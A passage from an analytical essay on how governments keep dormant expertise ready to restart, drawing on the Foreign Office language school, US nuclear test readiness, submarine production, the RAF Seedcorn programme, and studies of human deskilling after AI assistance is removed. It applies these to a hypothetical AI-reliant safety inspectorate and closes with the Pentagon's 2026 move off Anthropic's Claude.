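The Foreign Office opened a language centre in 1978, closed it in 2007 and sent its students to private firms across London, according to Civil Service World's *FCO launches new language academy* (2013). The foreign secretary, William Hague, announced a new school in September 2011, and it opened two years later with 40 classrooms and space for up to 1,000 full-time and part-time students a year. At the opening, Hague called the closure "an act of supreme short-sightedness" that had saved relatively little money (*Foreign Secretary opens Foreign Office language school*, 2013).

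The extra teaching was cheap by government standards. Hague had promised up to £1 million more a year for it, according to the Association for Language Learning's *FCO to spend £1m more per year teaching languages to staff*. This was a 30% increase, so the department had been spending about £3.3 million a year. He also raised the number of overseas posts for Mandarin speakers by 40%, and for speakers of Arabic, Portuguese and Latin American Spanish by 20%. These posts gave officers a reason to learn the languages and somewhere to use them.

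Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2014) records that 813 people had studied 45 languages at the school in a little over a year. But many of them were taking lunchtime or evening classes. After four months, only 88 of the more than 300 people using the school each week were full-time students, according to the Foreign Office. The number of students is therefore a poor measure of how many people could work in a foreign language, just as the FAA's headcount overstated how many people could direct aircraft.

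The Foreign Office had a school again, but a private company ran it and the department no longer employed its own teachers. In 2021 the department, by then the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), was again looking for a contractor to run a language school and train its staff, according to its tender. Contractors can teach well, but a department that changes supplier every few years may lose teachers who know what its diplomats need.

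The 27% figure for Russian posts dates from only 18 months after the school opened. If its Russian course took about as long as the American one, hardly more than one group of full-time students could have finished by then. The figure is better evidence of earlier neglect than of the quality of the new school's teaching.

Ian Proud, a Russian-speaking former diplomat who served in Moscow, gives later and more relevant exam results in *The procession of university language closures will trip up UK diplomacy* (2025). Across all languages, 30% of officers whom the department pays to study full time fail the exam or never take it. The results are much worse for some of the languages the department most needs. The table's last column is the cost per student divided by the share who reach the standard.

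| Language | Highest cost per student | Share reaching the standard | Highest cost per successful student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | £240,000 | 36% | £667,000 |
| Mandarin | £262,000 | 54% | £485,000 |
| Russian | £167,000 | 60% | £278,000 |

Proud gives the costs as maximums, so the average cost per success must be lower. Officers who narrowly fail may still speak well enough to be useful. Proud wrote the article to argue for a change of policy. He blames the outsourced teaching and says freelance teachers increasingly want to teach online. Without pass rates from before 2007, we cannot tell whether the old school did better.

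The overall pass rate of 70% happens to match the completion rate in the inspectorate's worked example. If reviewing were as hard to teach as Mandarin, which has a 54% pass rate, the inspectorate would need about 28 years instead of 18.5 to reach full strength. A planner who used the average for all trainees could therefore badly misjudge how long it takes to train the specialists who matter most.

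### Short postings and careers for generalists

Diplomats and officers change jobs more often than most safety reviewers, which wastes some of their training. Suppose an Arabic course takes two years, 36% of students reach the standard, and each of those students serves one posting in the region. The department then pays for about 5.6 years of study for each posting it fills with a qualified speaker. If every successful student served a second posting there, this would fall to about 2.8 years, excluding refresher training. Persuading trained people to return could save as much study time as doubling the pass rate.

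When staff change posts, an agency loses more regional knowledge than language skill. A new head of the Russia desk may speak excellent Russian but know little about the previous year's negotiations. If she leaves after 12 months, her successor has to learn about them from scratch, and colleagues in other departments have to work out how far to trust the new person. The office therefore keeps losing this knowledge of past dealings and working relationships even when it is fully staffed.

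Frequent moves have advantages. An officer who spends her whole career on one country may become too attached to her theory about it, and a foreign ministry needs senior people who can compare problems across regions. But promoting people for breadth gives them a good reason to leave a specialism just as they become useful.

Specialists may also have little influence if generalists make the decisions. Ian Bond of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, told MPs in 2017 that the Foreign Office had a few expert research analysts, but he doubted that their views reached ministers when officials in the policy departments disagreed. Training more analysts would not have solved that problem. An inspectorate could avoid it by requiring a qualified reviewer's agreement before a manager approved a case.

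Intelligence agencies face a further delay because recruits have to pass security vetting before they can see secret material. They can study a language while they wait, but they can't practise on real intelligence. An inspectorate that dealt with sensitive nuclear sites might have the same problem, so it should start vetting recruits before their training begins.

### When universities stop teaching the subject

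A government can rebuild faster if its recruits already know the language. In the 2015 debate, Baroness Coussins said the number of students starting degrees in Russian and east European studies had fallen by 51% in ten years. Only 14 British universities still offered Russian as a single subject. Entries for the school-leaving exam in Russian had nearly tripled over 20 years, to almost 1,200, but she thought most of the rise came from native speakers from abroad, mainly at private schools.

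More universities cut language teaching in 2025. Proud reports that Nottingham, which had one of the UK's largest language departments, suspended applications to its foreign-language degrees, and that Leicester was consulting on ending its programmes. Cardiff, Sheffield, Lancashire and Aberdeen had already made or proposed cuts. Nottingham had a £30 million funding shortfall, and fewer students wanted these courses. Applications to study Mandarin had fallen 21% since 2012.

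Universities may matter less for teaching the language itself than these figures suggest. Colonel Sue Ann Sandusky, a graduate of the Defense Language Institute, said its students reach a standard that most four-year university courses don't come close to. She was praising her own school, but 64 weeks of full-time study could well produce better speakers than a few classes a week. A government with enough money could therefore teach beginners itself.

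A language school would find it much harder to replace the historians and economists who study a region. The Foreign Affairs Committee wanted the Foreign Office to draw on universities and think tanks for their kind of expertise while it trained its own specialists. If university departments close, the government loses outside experts it could consult or hire in a crisis, as well as future recruits.

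Proud argues that the government has contributed to the decline by giving students little sign that it wants linguists. He suggests language apprenticeships and a graduate entry scheme. According to Malhotra (2025), in *Mandarin Language*, the FCDO has started something similar for China, with a special route in its graduate programme. It will take years to tell whether this route produces experienced analysts.

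The same decline could affect safety engineering if many inspectorates came to rely on AI and stopped recruiting reviewers. Students would have less reason to choose the subject and universities less reason to teach it. When the inspectorates needed people again, they might have to wait for universities to hire lecturers and produce graduates before they could start training new reviewers. They could reduce this risk by hiring a few graduates every year, even while the AI system worked well.

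## Keeping a capability ready to restart

Hiring a few graduates every year is one way to prepare for a faster recovery. Governments have tried several others. A warm base keeps the work going on a small scale. A reserve cadre is a small group of practised experts kept available to train and lead a larger force. Knowledge capture means recording what experts know, in interviews, archives, manuals or software, before they leave. Of the programmes described here, only the British reserve cadre has had to restart a capability that had stopped.

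### Readiness to test nuclear weapons

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. A year later President Clinton directed the Energy Department to stay able to test again within two to three years of an order. That is still the goal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

The weapons laboratories maintain this ability by practising parts of the job, mainly through subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They carried out 34 between 1992 and May 2024, or about one a year, whereas the country had averaged about 22 nuclear tests a year between 1945 and 1992. On 30 September 2026, NNSA also set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). Work like this also lets staff practise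 running an underground experiment.

*Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020) describes the many additional steps that a real nuclear test requires. Workers drill a hole that may be thousands of feet deep and lower the device into it on a rack of instruments. They run cables to the surface, then fill the hole with sand, gravel and plugs to keep radioactive gas from escaping. NNSA divides the work into at least 14 specialised areas. A Sandia scientist whom Steeves quotes compares the laboratories to an athlete, who "cannot exercise 20 percent of the skill base" and then perform fully on the day.

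Estimates of how long it would take to restart nuclear testing range from months to a decade, partly because people have different kinds of test in mind. In The War Zone's *Experts Explain How Reviving Nuclear Weapons Tests Would Actually Happen*, Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, gave three of the figures in the table. Steeves reports the longest estimate.

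| Kind of test | Time needed | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple explosion | 6 to 10 months | Kristensen |
| Existing weapon, limited instruments | Within 36 months | Official policy since 2022 |
| Existing weapon, full instruments | 24 to 36 months | Kristensen |
| New warhead | About 60 months | Kristensen |
| Return to underground testing | 5 to 10 years | Two former test experts |

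A Pentagon official agreed that a nuclear test with minimal instruments would take only months (Defense Daily, *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada*). But such a test would mainly show other countries that the United States was willing to test, and would provide little of the data scientists need to judge an ageing warhead. Similarly, an inspectorate could claim to be ready because its staff could sign off a case by hand, even if they could no longer find the faults in it.

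The longest estimate reflects how much of the nuclear testing program has been lost. At the peak, about 4,000 people at Los Alamos and 7,000 in Nevada worked on testing, and only a fraction as many do now. The large crane was sold for scrap. The special cables that stop gas from leaking out have lain in the desert for nearly 30 years, and nobody makes them any more. Las Vegas has also grown, from about 700,000 people in 1992 to about 2.1 million now. Steeves relied heavily on retired testers, who may overrate their own experience, but that bias would not explain the missing crane or cable supplier.

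In 2012 the National Academies concluded that safety and environmental rules would delay a nuclear test more than technical problems would. The 2022 policy assumes that the government will overcome these legal barriers. A president can waive the rules in a national emergency, but a waiver would not make the test safer. Wendee Brunish, who used to lead the Los Alamos group responsible for keeping radioactive material underground, considers the loss of expertise in containment the most serious. In 1970 a test called Baneberry leaked a large radioactive cloud, and some of the fallout reached Vermont.

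The cost of readiness is also hard to determine. NNSA has had no separate budget for it since fiscal 2010 and pays for it through broader research programmes. For fiscal 2027 NNSA requested $4.57 billion for the main programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), but much of that work would be necessary even if nobody wanted another test. The request has no line for nuclear testing (ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026)). In July 2026 GAO reported that NNSA had ranked 46 investments in scientific facilities over 20 years but had not fully assessed the cost of the staff needed to use them.

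Readiness is easier to neglect when it shares a budget with other work. Scheber (2025), in a journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, wants the government to find out what the laboratories can still do, restore the ability to run a fully instrumented test within two years, and hold money in escrow so preparations could start at once. The case against spending much more is that the laboratories may never need to test. Marvin Adams, a senior NNSA official under President Biden, said the laboratories could get the information they needed from subcritical experiments and other work, according to Arms Control Today's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*.

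In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, but in July 2026 GAO still described the moratorium as in force. The official target has therefore gone untested for more than 30 years. According to Steeves, the laboratories had not made a formal estimate to check it against. For a test that is both safe and informative, I put more weight on the estimate of five to ten years than on the official target, because the target leaves out some of the hardest parts.

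### Keeping submarine production going

A factory that keeps building at a low rate is a more complete warm base, because its workers still do the whole job. In January 1993, with few submarines on order, the Pentagon asked RAND to compare slow, continuous production with closing the line and restarting it later. It worried that the industry would be hard to rebuild after a shutdown, according to *The U.S. Submarine Production Base* (Birkler, Schank and colleagues, 1994).

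One way to keep the line busy was to build a third Seawolf-class submarine. It would cost about $2.4 billion, of which the Navy still needed $1.5 billion in 1996. Cancelling it would have saved the $1.5 billion but might have added about $500 million in other costs. Building it therefore cost about $1 billion more than cancelling it, and gave the Navy another submarine as well as keeping the line busy.

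The United States went on building nuclear submarines, so the policy avoided a restart, but it did not preserve the ability to expand production. The Navy has generally ordered two Virginia-class submarines a year since fiscal 2011, but the yards have never built them that fast and have built only about 1.1 to 1.2 a year since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project*. Congress has spent billions of dollars since fiscal 2018 trying to speed up construction.

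Submarine production was slow partly because the supplier base shrank as orders fell. *The Sinking Submarine Industrial Base* puts the number of suppliers at around 17,000 during earlier submarine programmes and about 3,000 by 2017. War on the Rocks reports that a fifth of critical jobs were unfilled and that the Navy thought the industry needed to hire 100,000 people between 2022 and 2032. The slow production came decades after orders fell, so it must have other causes too. But an order for one submarine can keep a shipyard's core staff together without giving thousands of small firms enough work to survive.

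An inspectorate has suppliers too, such as the laboratories that test materials for it and the firms that maintain its calculation software. If the inspectorate reviewed only a few cases by hand, these suppliers might not find it worth staying in the business.

### Lending aircrew to allies

In 2010 Britain retired its Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft and cancelled the upgraded Nimrod that was meant to replace it. Maritime patrol crews hunt submarines and help with searches at sea, and these skills fade quickly without practice. The Royal Air Force no longer had an aircraft to practise on, so it placed some of its people with the Australian, Canadian and New Zealand air forces and the US Navy, in a programme called Seedcorn.

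The programme was small and cheap. In 2012 it had 33 people and a budget of £3.2 million, or about £97,000 per person, according to a Flight International article quoted in SLDinfo's *Canada, the UK and the Seedcorn Program* (2017). A few years later, the UK Defence Journal reported 32 people abroad under Seedcorn, seven more on ordinary exchanges and 115 in other flying jobs in Britain. *Harvesting the Rewards of Multinational Cooperation* (Paget, 2021) puts Seedcorn's total cost by June 2016 at £14.1 million and the cost of the new aircraft programme at £3 billion, so Seedcorn cost about 0.5% as much.

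| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2010 | Britain gives up maritime patrol aircraft |
| 2012 | Seedcorn begins |
| 2015 | The government decides to buy nine American P-8 Poseidons |
| January 2019 | The first complete RAF crew starts training in Florida |
| February 2020 | The first P-8 lands in Britain |
| April 2020 | The RAF declares an initial operating capability |
| August 2020 | A British P-8 tracks a Russian warship on its first operational mission |

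The RAF took between four and five years to go from the decision to initial capability, but only about two months from the first landing in Britain. A lack of trained people was clearly not what delayed it. The RAF reports that Seedcorn members also taught the six-month course for new crews alongside US Navy staff, which is the kind of work a reserve cadre is kept for.

Air Vice-Marshal Gerry Mayhew called Seedcorn "vital". Captain Tony Rossi, who managed the P-8 programme for the US Navy, called it "a great victory" and said British crews already had about 1,000 hours on the aircraft, according to the UK Defence Journal. But Mayhew was praising his own service, and Rossi was speaking about a customer. The British crews' success in US Navy anti-submarine competitions is better evidence of their skill, though it doesn't show how much time Seedcorn saved. The US Navy could probably have trained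 from scratch some of the 115 people in other flying jobs.

Besides preserving old skills, the placements with the US Navy taught crews to operate the P-8 before Britain had decided to buy it. Crews would have needed retraining even if they had kept practising on Nimrods, because the P-8 is not a like-for-like replacement, as SLDinfo's *Keeping Skill Sets Alive While Waiting for a Replacement Aircraft* points out. However, FlightGlobal reported in 2015 that Seedcorn crews served in test and evaluation squadrons and took no part in their hosts' frontline operations.

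Britain also prepared for its new aircraft carriers by training people with American forces. Paget describes a programme to train at least 300 people before the carriers entered service. In 2013 Chief Petty Officer Stacy Gager became the first Royal Navy sailor to qualify to direct aircraft on the deck of an American carrier, after training aboard the USS Dwight D. Eisenhower. Pilots from the Royal Navy and the RAF learned to fly the F-35 with the US Marine Corps, and 120 British personnel were training in the United States in 2017.

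A reserve cadre can't do the job at home until the capability is restored. Britain had no maritime patrol aircraft for almost ten years, and Seedcorn did nothing to keep British firms building them. Seedcorn also depended on allies who still flew such aircraft and were willing to host British personnel. Britain has since become a host. Aurora Newspaper's *RAF, RCAF blend ‘right mix’ as P8 conversion courses continue* (2025) describes eight Canadian aircrew chosen to train with the RAF in Scotland in a programme also called Seedcorn.

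An inspectorate could send reviewers to a foreign regulator that still does its reviews by hand. The placements would have to begin before that regulator adopted the same AI system, and the reviewers would need to return home often enough to keep up with their own country's rules and plants.

### Recording what weapons scientists know

Recording what experts know requires neither allies nor ongoing work. By 2012 the Livermore laboratory had spent ten years interviewing retiring scientists, recording the interviews on paper and video, and storing them in a database with plans and drawings. Interviewers asked what a series of tests had involved or why a scientist had chosen a particular approach. Los Alamos has a larger archive. Steeves reports that the laboratory is cataloguing and digitising 75 years of classified films, drawings and scientists' notes, partly to help future staff understand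 how to run a test.

Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, asked Livermore's senior managers whether they worried about a gap between staff who had taken part in nuclear tests and those who had not. They replied that the retirement interviews "covered it all", but Buffett argued that the interviews at best filled gaps in explicit knowledge. Livermore had fewer than 20 people with test experience on its payroll, including retired staff who had come back.

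Buffett's evidence is limited, since it comes mostly from one visit and one official, and nobody tested whether the recordings helped a newcomer. Still, it fits Collins's finding that laser builders often did not know which of their habits mattered.

Archives are still worth funding, since better records of how to make Fogbank might have saved some of the relearning. Buffett thought Livermore's work on assessing foreign weapons programmes was more likely to pass on tacit knowledge, because it brought scientists together to solve a real problem. Los Alamos often has retired testers guide younger staff through exercises in Nevada, so the staff can ask them questions when something goes wrong.

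After Germany decided to close its reactors, its radiation protection office still needed experts until the last plant shut, but few students wanted to enter the field. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs several American nuclear plants, expected 70% of its workforce to retire between 2002 and 2013. It ranked jobs by how much critical knowledge it stood to lose, and found the greatest risk in specialist posts that involved solving unusual problems. An inspectorate that interviews its staff to preserve their knowledge should therefore probably begin with the reviewers whom colleagues consult about strange cases, rather than with those closest to retirement.

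### What readiness might cost an inspectorate

Suppose an inspectorate used to have 500 qualified reviewers and now uses AI for most of its cases, but still has people fully review 10% of them. All the figures below are assumptions, chosen to show how the costs compare:

- A reviewer costs £100,000 a year including overheads, which is close to the cost of a Seedcorn placement in 2012. A trainee costs £60,000.
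- Reviewing 10% of cases by hand takes the equivalent of 50 full-time reviewers. Supervising the AI system on the other 90% takes 150.
- As in the earlier worked example, training takes four years, 70% of trainees qualify, and 8% of reviewers leave each year.
- Each arrangement has enough trainees to keep the number of practised reviewers steady, which means about two for every five reviewers.

If the AI system handled every case, the inspectorate would need about 167 supervisors. Keeping the human reviews adds about 33 people, or £3.3 million a year, plus the cost of trainees. The inspectorate could assign these reviews to 50 specialists or have all 200 staff spend a quarter of their time on them. The table also includes a reserve cadre of 30 reviewers placed abroad and an archive of interviews with 300 departing reviewers. Each interview takes four weeks of paid time, split between the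 reviewer and the people who record and index the answers.

| Arrangement | Extra cost | Cases people could review at once | Years to regain 500 reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews only | £2.4 million, once | None | No estimate without teachers |
| 30 reviewers abroad | £3.7 million a year | 6% | 32 |
| 50 specialists | £4.5 million a year | 10% | 26 |
| 200 reviewers, a quarter of their time | £8.2 million a year | 40% | 10.5 |

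The last column uses the mentoring model with one trainee per reviewer. With two trainees each, the times would fall to about 15, 12 and 5 years, if training did not slow down. At 25% a year, the fastest growth allowed in RAND's submarine simulation, 50 specialists would become 500 in about ten years. Even so, reviewing 10% of cases by hand does not make an inspectorate ready to review all of them, and its readiness depends heavily on how many people share that 10%.

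Sharing the work leaves each person with little practice. If the inspectorate handles 1,000 cases a year, its 200 reviewers and roughly 80 trainees have only 100 human reviews to share. They would need to practise on old cases as well, and the inspectorate would have to test the reviewers and trainees regularly to check that a quarter of their time was enough. If it wasn't, the 40% in the table would be too high.

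The inspectorate might not need to pay for the shared arrangement immediately. At first, most of the 150 people who supervise the AI system would be former reviewers, and a refresher course could prepare them to review cases by hand again. If 8% left each year, half of them would be gone after about eight years, and their replacements might never have reviewed a case by hand. The inspectorate could start with 50 specialists and move to the shared arrangement over those eight years, provided it tested the supervisors' skills in the meantime.

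It would also have to choose the human-reviewed cases carefully. Managers with a backlog would be tempted to send people the easy ones, which would preserve the wrong skills. A random sample would give reviewers a realistic mixture, and would also check the AI system if the system reviewed the same cases separately. Suppose 1% of all cases contained a certain kind of fault that the system missed. A random sample of 100 cases a year would have a 63% chance of including at least one such case in the first year and a 95% chance within three years, although the human reviewer would still have to spot the fault.

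The finance ministry might be harder to persuade than the reviewers. Cutting the staff from 500 to 167 would save £33 million a year before paying for the AI system, and the shared arrangement would use up about a quarter of that saving. In a good year, that spending would look like waste. If it had a separate budget line, somebody would at least have to decide openly to cut it. The inspectorate could also hold money in escrow, as Scheber suggests, so that it could start recruiting without waiting for the next budget if the AI system failed. Going from 80 trainees to 200 would cost about £7 million in the first year.

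## What happens when AI assistance is taken away

If the AI system failed, the inspectorate would depend at first on the former reviewers who had been supervising it. The comparison of readiness costs assumed that a refresher course could prepare them to review cases by hand again. Researchers have recently started to measure how people perform after they lose access to AI, and several studies found that they did worse. But none of the studies described here that found a decline retested the same people weeks later to see whether they had recovered.

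The US Department of Defense also had to stop using an AI system, Anthropic's Claude, in 2026. It moved the work to other companies' AI, so its experience is evidence about changing suppliers rather than going back to human work.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious growths on the screen.

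In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced such a system for a trial that used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

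If AI caused this decline, it did so within months, even though the endoscopists still did nearly half of their examinations without it. That would suggest that having 200 reviewers each spend a quarter of their time on human reviews might not preserve their skills, because they would get less practice than the Polish endoscopists did.

However, the patients also changed. After AI arrived they were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who are more likely to have adenomas. Adjusting for age, sex and symptoms hardly altered the result. Other changes are harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, and Budzyń and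 colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel.

Another reason for doubt is that endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. AI may have made them less careful even while they were using it, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI. The difference could also be due to chance.

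*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. I find this convincing for only one of the two. The number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, which is almost as large a proportional drop as in the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did stay level. The endoscopists may therefore have missed mainly the less serious growths, although the study included only about 90 advanced adenomas, so a moderate change could easily have gone undetected.

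In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that endoscopists may redirect their attention when a tool reliably does part of the job, for example by watching each frame less closely and concentrating on exposing the whole bowel lining. Van de Sande and colleagues recommended regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and that the field now needed proper trials.

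### A Norwegian trial that removed the AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that came closer to the inspectorate's problem, because the endoscopists stopped using AI altogether. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 mm across.

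| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before it. The less experienced group appeared to improve, but the improvement disappeared after adjusting for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured them, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore fade once people stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians did their final examinations on average about four months after their AI-assisted ones, which would have given them time to recover.

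This is a hopeful explanation, but the trial did not show anyone declining and then recovering. It gives one average for the whole final stage, so a dip in the first few weeks might not show. The experienced group's results are also compatible with a lasting fall of up to about five percentage points, which is not much smaller than the Polish one.

The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to recover from. They found no more polyps with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software and used it little. The less experienced group did benefit from AI, so it had more to lose. But its final examinations were on average about 17 months after its first ones, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss. Three of its seven members did 25 or fewer examinations in the final stage.

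The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues describe. The endoscopists' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, but they also gained three years of experience.

The evidence that AI causes a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists is weak. An inspectorate's supervisors may still be at risk, because a reviewer who only checks an AI system's finished report gives up much more of the work than an endoscopist using AI, who still steers the camera and looks at the bowel.

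### Experiments with fractions and reading

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from changes in patients or workload because researchers randomly assign who gets it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with people recruited online. In each, one group had an AI assistant beside the problems and the other did not. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

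The table shows the average share of those last three problems that people solved. The effect size is the gap between the groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Task | People analysed | Had used AI | Never had AI | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 |

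The effect measured in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass this test by copying answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. The second experiment avoided this bias by using a test given before the AI appeared, and its effect was less than half as large.

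People who had used AI also gave up more often. In the first experiment, they skipped 20% of the last problems, compared with 11% in the other group. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8%, compared with 1%. The difference in the second experiment was smaller and could have been due to chance.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions. The people with AI had probably practised less during the session and then made less effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, so working alone feels harder than before. The participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on correct answers. A safety reviewer has much stronger reasons to finish a difficult calculation, but might still stop looking for faults too early after getting used to an AI system that took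 seconds.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the last problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same share as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although their scores beforehand were similar.

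Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately after removing the AI. They say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, so the experiments don't help estimate recovery time.

### Logic puzzles

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, followed 124 American graduates learning to solve logic puzzles. In each puzzle, they had to put six objects in an order that satisfied five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then had a 20-minute period in which two of the three groups could get help, and finally worked alone again. Those two groups could spend points to have a simulated AI reveal an object's position, and each reveal took more points in one group than in the other.

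All three groups improved. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the high-price group and 1.32 in the low-price group. The difference between 1.95 and 1.32 could well be due to chance. After the AI was taken away, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the low-price group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. Low-priced AI help may therefore have slowed learning, but it did not make people worse than when they started.

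Unlike Liu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues paid participants for correct answers, and paid slightly more per puzzle in the last stage. These payments may be why accuracy held up. If so, part of the decline in the fraction experiments came from a loss of motivation, which an employer could reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

How often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved. People who spent more of the 20 minutes working on their own before asking tended to improve more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an inspectorate could take the simple precaution of requiring reviewers to write down their own view of a case before they see the AI system's conclusions.

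The puzzle study also found that people's performance with AI overstated how well they would do without it. Predictions based on the middle stage overestimated AI users' later speed by about 6% and slightly underestimated everyone else's. The error would probably be much larger in a job where the AI did most of the work. An inspectorate should therefore never use its AI-assisted output to judge whether its staff could do the work without AI. Like Liu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues tested people only in the same session, so they could not observe recovery.

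### How to measure recovery

Longer studies of AI users do not fill this gap. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, followed small groups of students and academic staff for six months but never took their AI away. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by André Barcaui that found lasting harm to undergraduates' performance after AI-assisted coursework. That suggests students may learn less in the first place, which is a different problem from experts losing existing skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on doctors' skill after exposure to AI only in the Polish study.

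Recovery could take days or many months, depending on what people have lost. If they have only become less attentive or less persistent, a few weeks of working alone might be enough. If they have gone years without practising, their skills will have decayed too, and the experiments on relearning are a better guide to how long recovery will take. The inspectorate's supervisors would probably become less attentive or persistent at first, and later lose skills as well.

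Measuring recovery takes a lot of data. A study needs about 820 examinations before the change and 820 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. To follow recovery month by month, it would need roughly 820 every month. Busy hospitals could manage this by pooling their data, but an inspectorate that did 100 human reviews a year would need about eight years to collect 820.

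Testing supervisors on old cases with known faults would be much quicker. A case with ten faults gives ten results, even if they are not fully independent. While its AI system still worked, an inspectorate could take 20 supervisors off it for three months and give them a different old case after one week, one month and three months. It would need to vary the order of the cases between supervisors, since some cases might be harder than others. This would show fairly cheaply whether supervisors regained their skills on their own or needed retraining.

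### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The Pentagon began using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, for classified work in 2024. It became part of the military's main intelligence systems, including the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs. Claude helped analysts sort satellite images and drone footage and identify possible targets.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. An internal memo allowed 180 days for this, until the end of August, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese article based on BBC reporting.

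The Pentagon missed that target. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The announcement that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools came on 5 October, 220 days after the designation and about 40 days late (BBC News Mundo, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

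The end date is uncertain. Michael said in September that the Maven work had moved months earlier, but several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if the October use was outside Maven.

A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not "plug and play", and that removing them is painful once they are part of other systems. The Air Force Research Laboratory also told contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). An inspectorate might similarly discover that the engineering firms it relied on were using the same faulty AI system.

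There is little evidence on how good the replacements were. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he was defending the decision and gave no measurements. An unnamed official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official was describing the Pentagon's general AI platform, which could not yet run agents or read an inbox, rather than the classified systems that had used Claude. Still, a replacement may be installed well before it becomes as useful as the old system.

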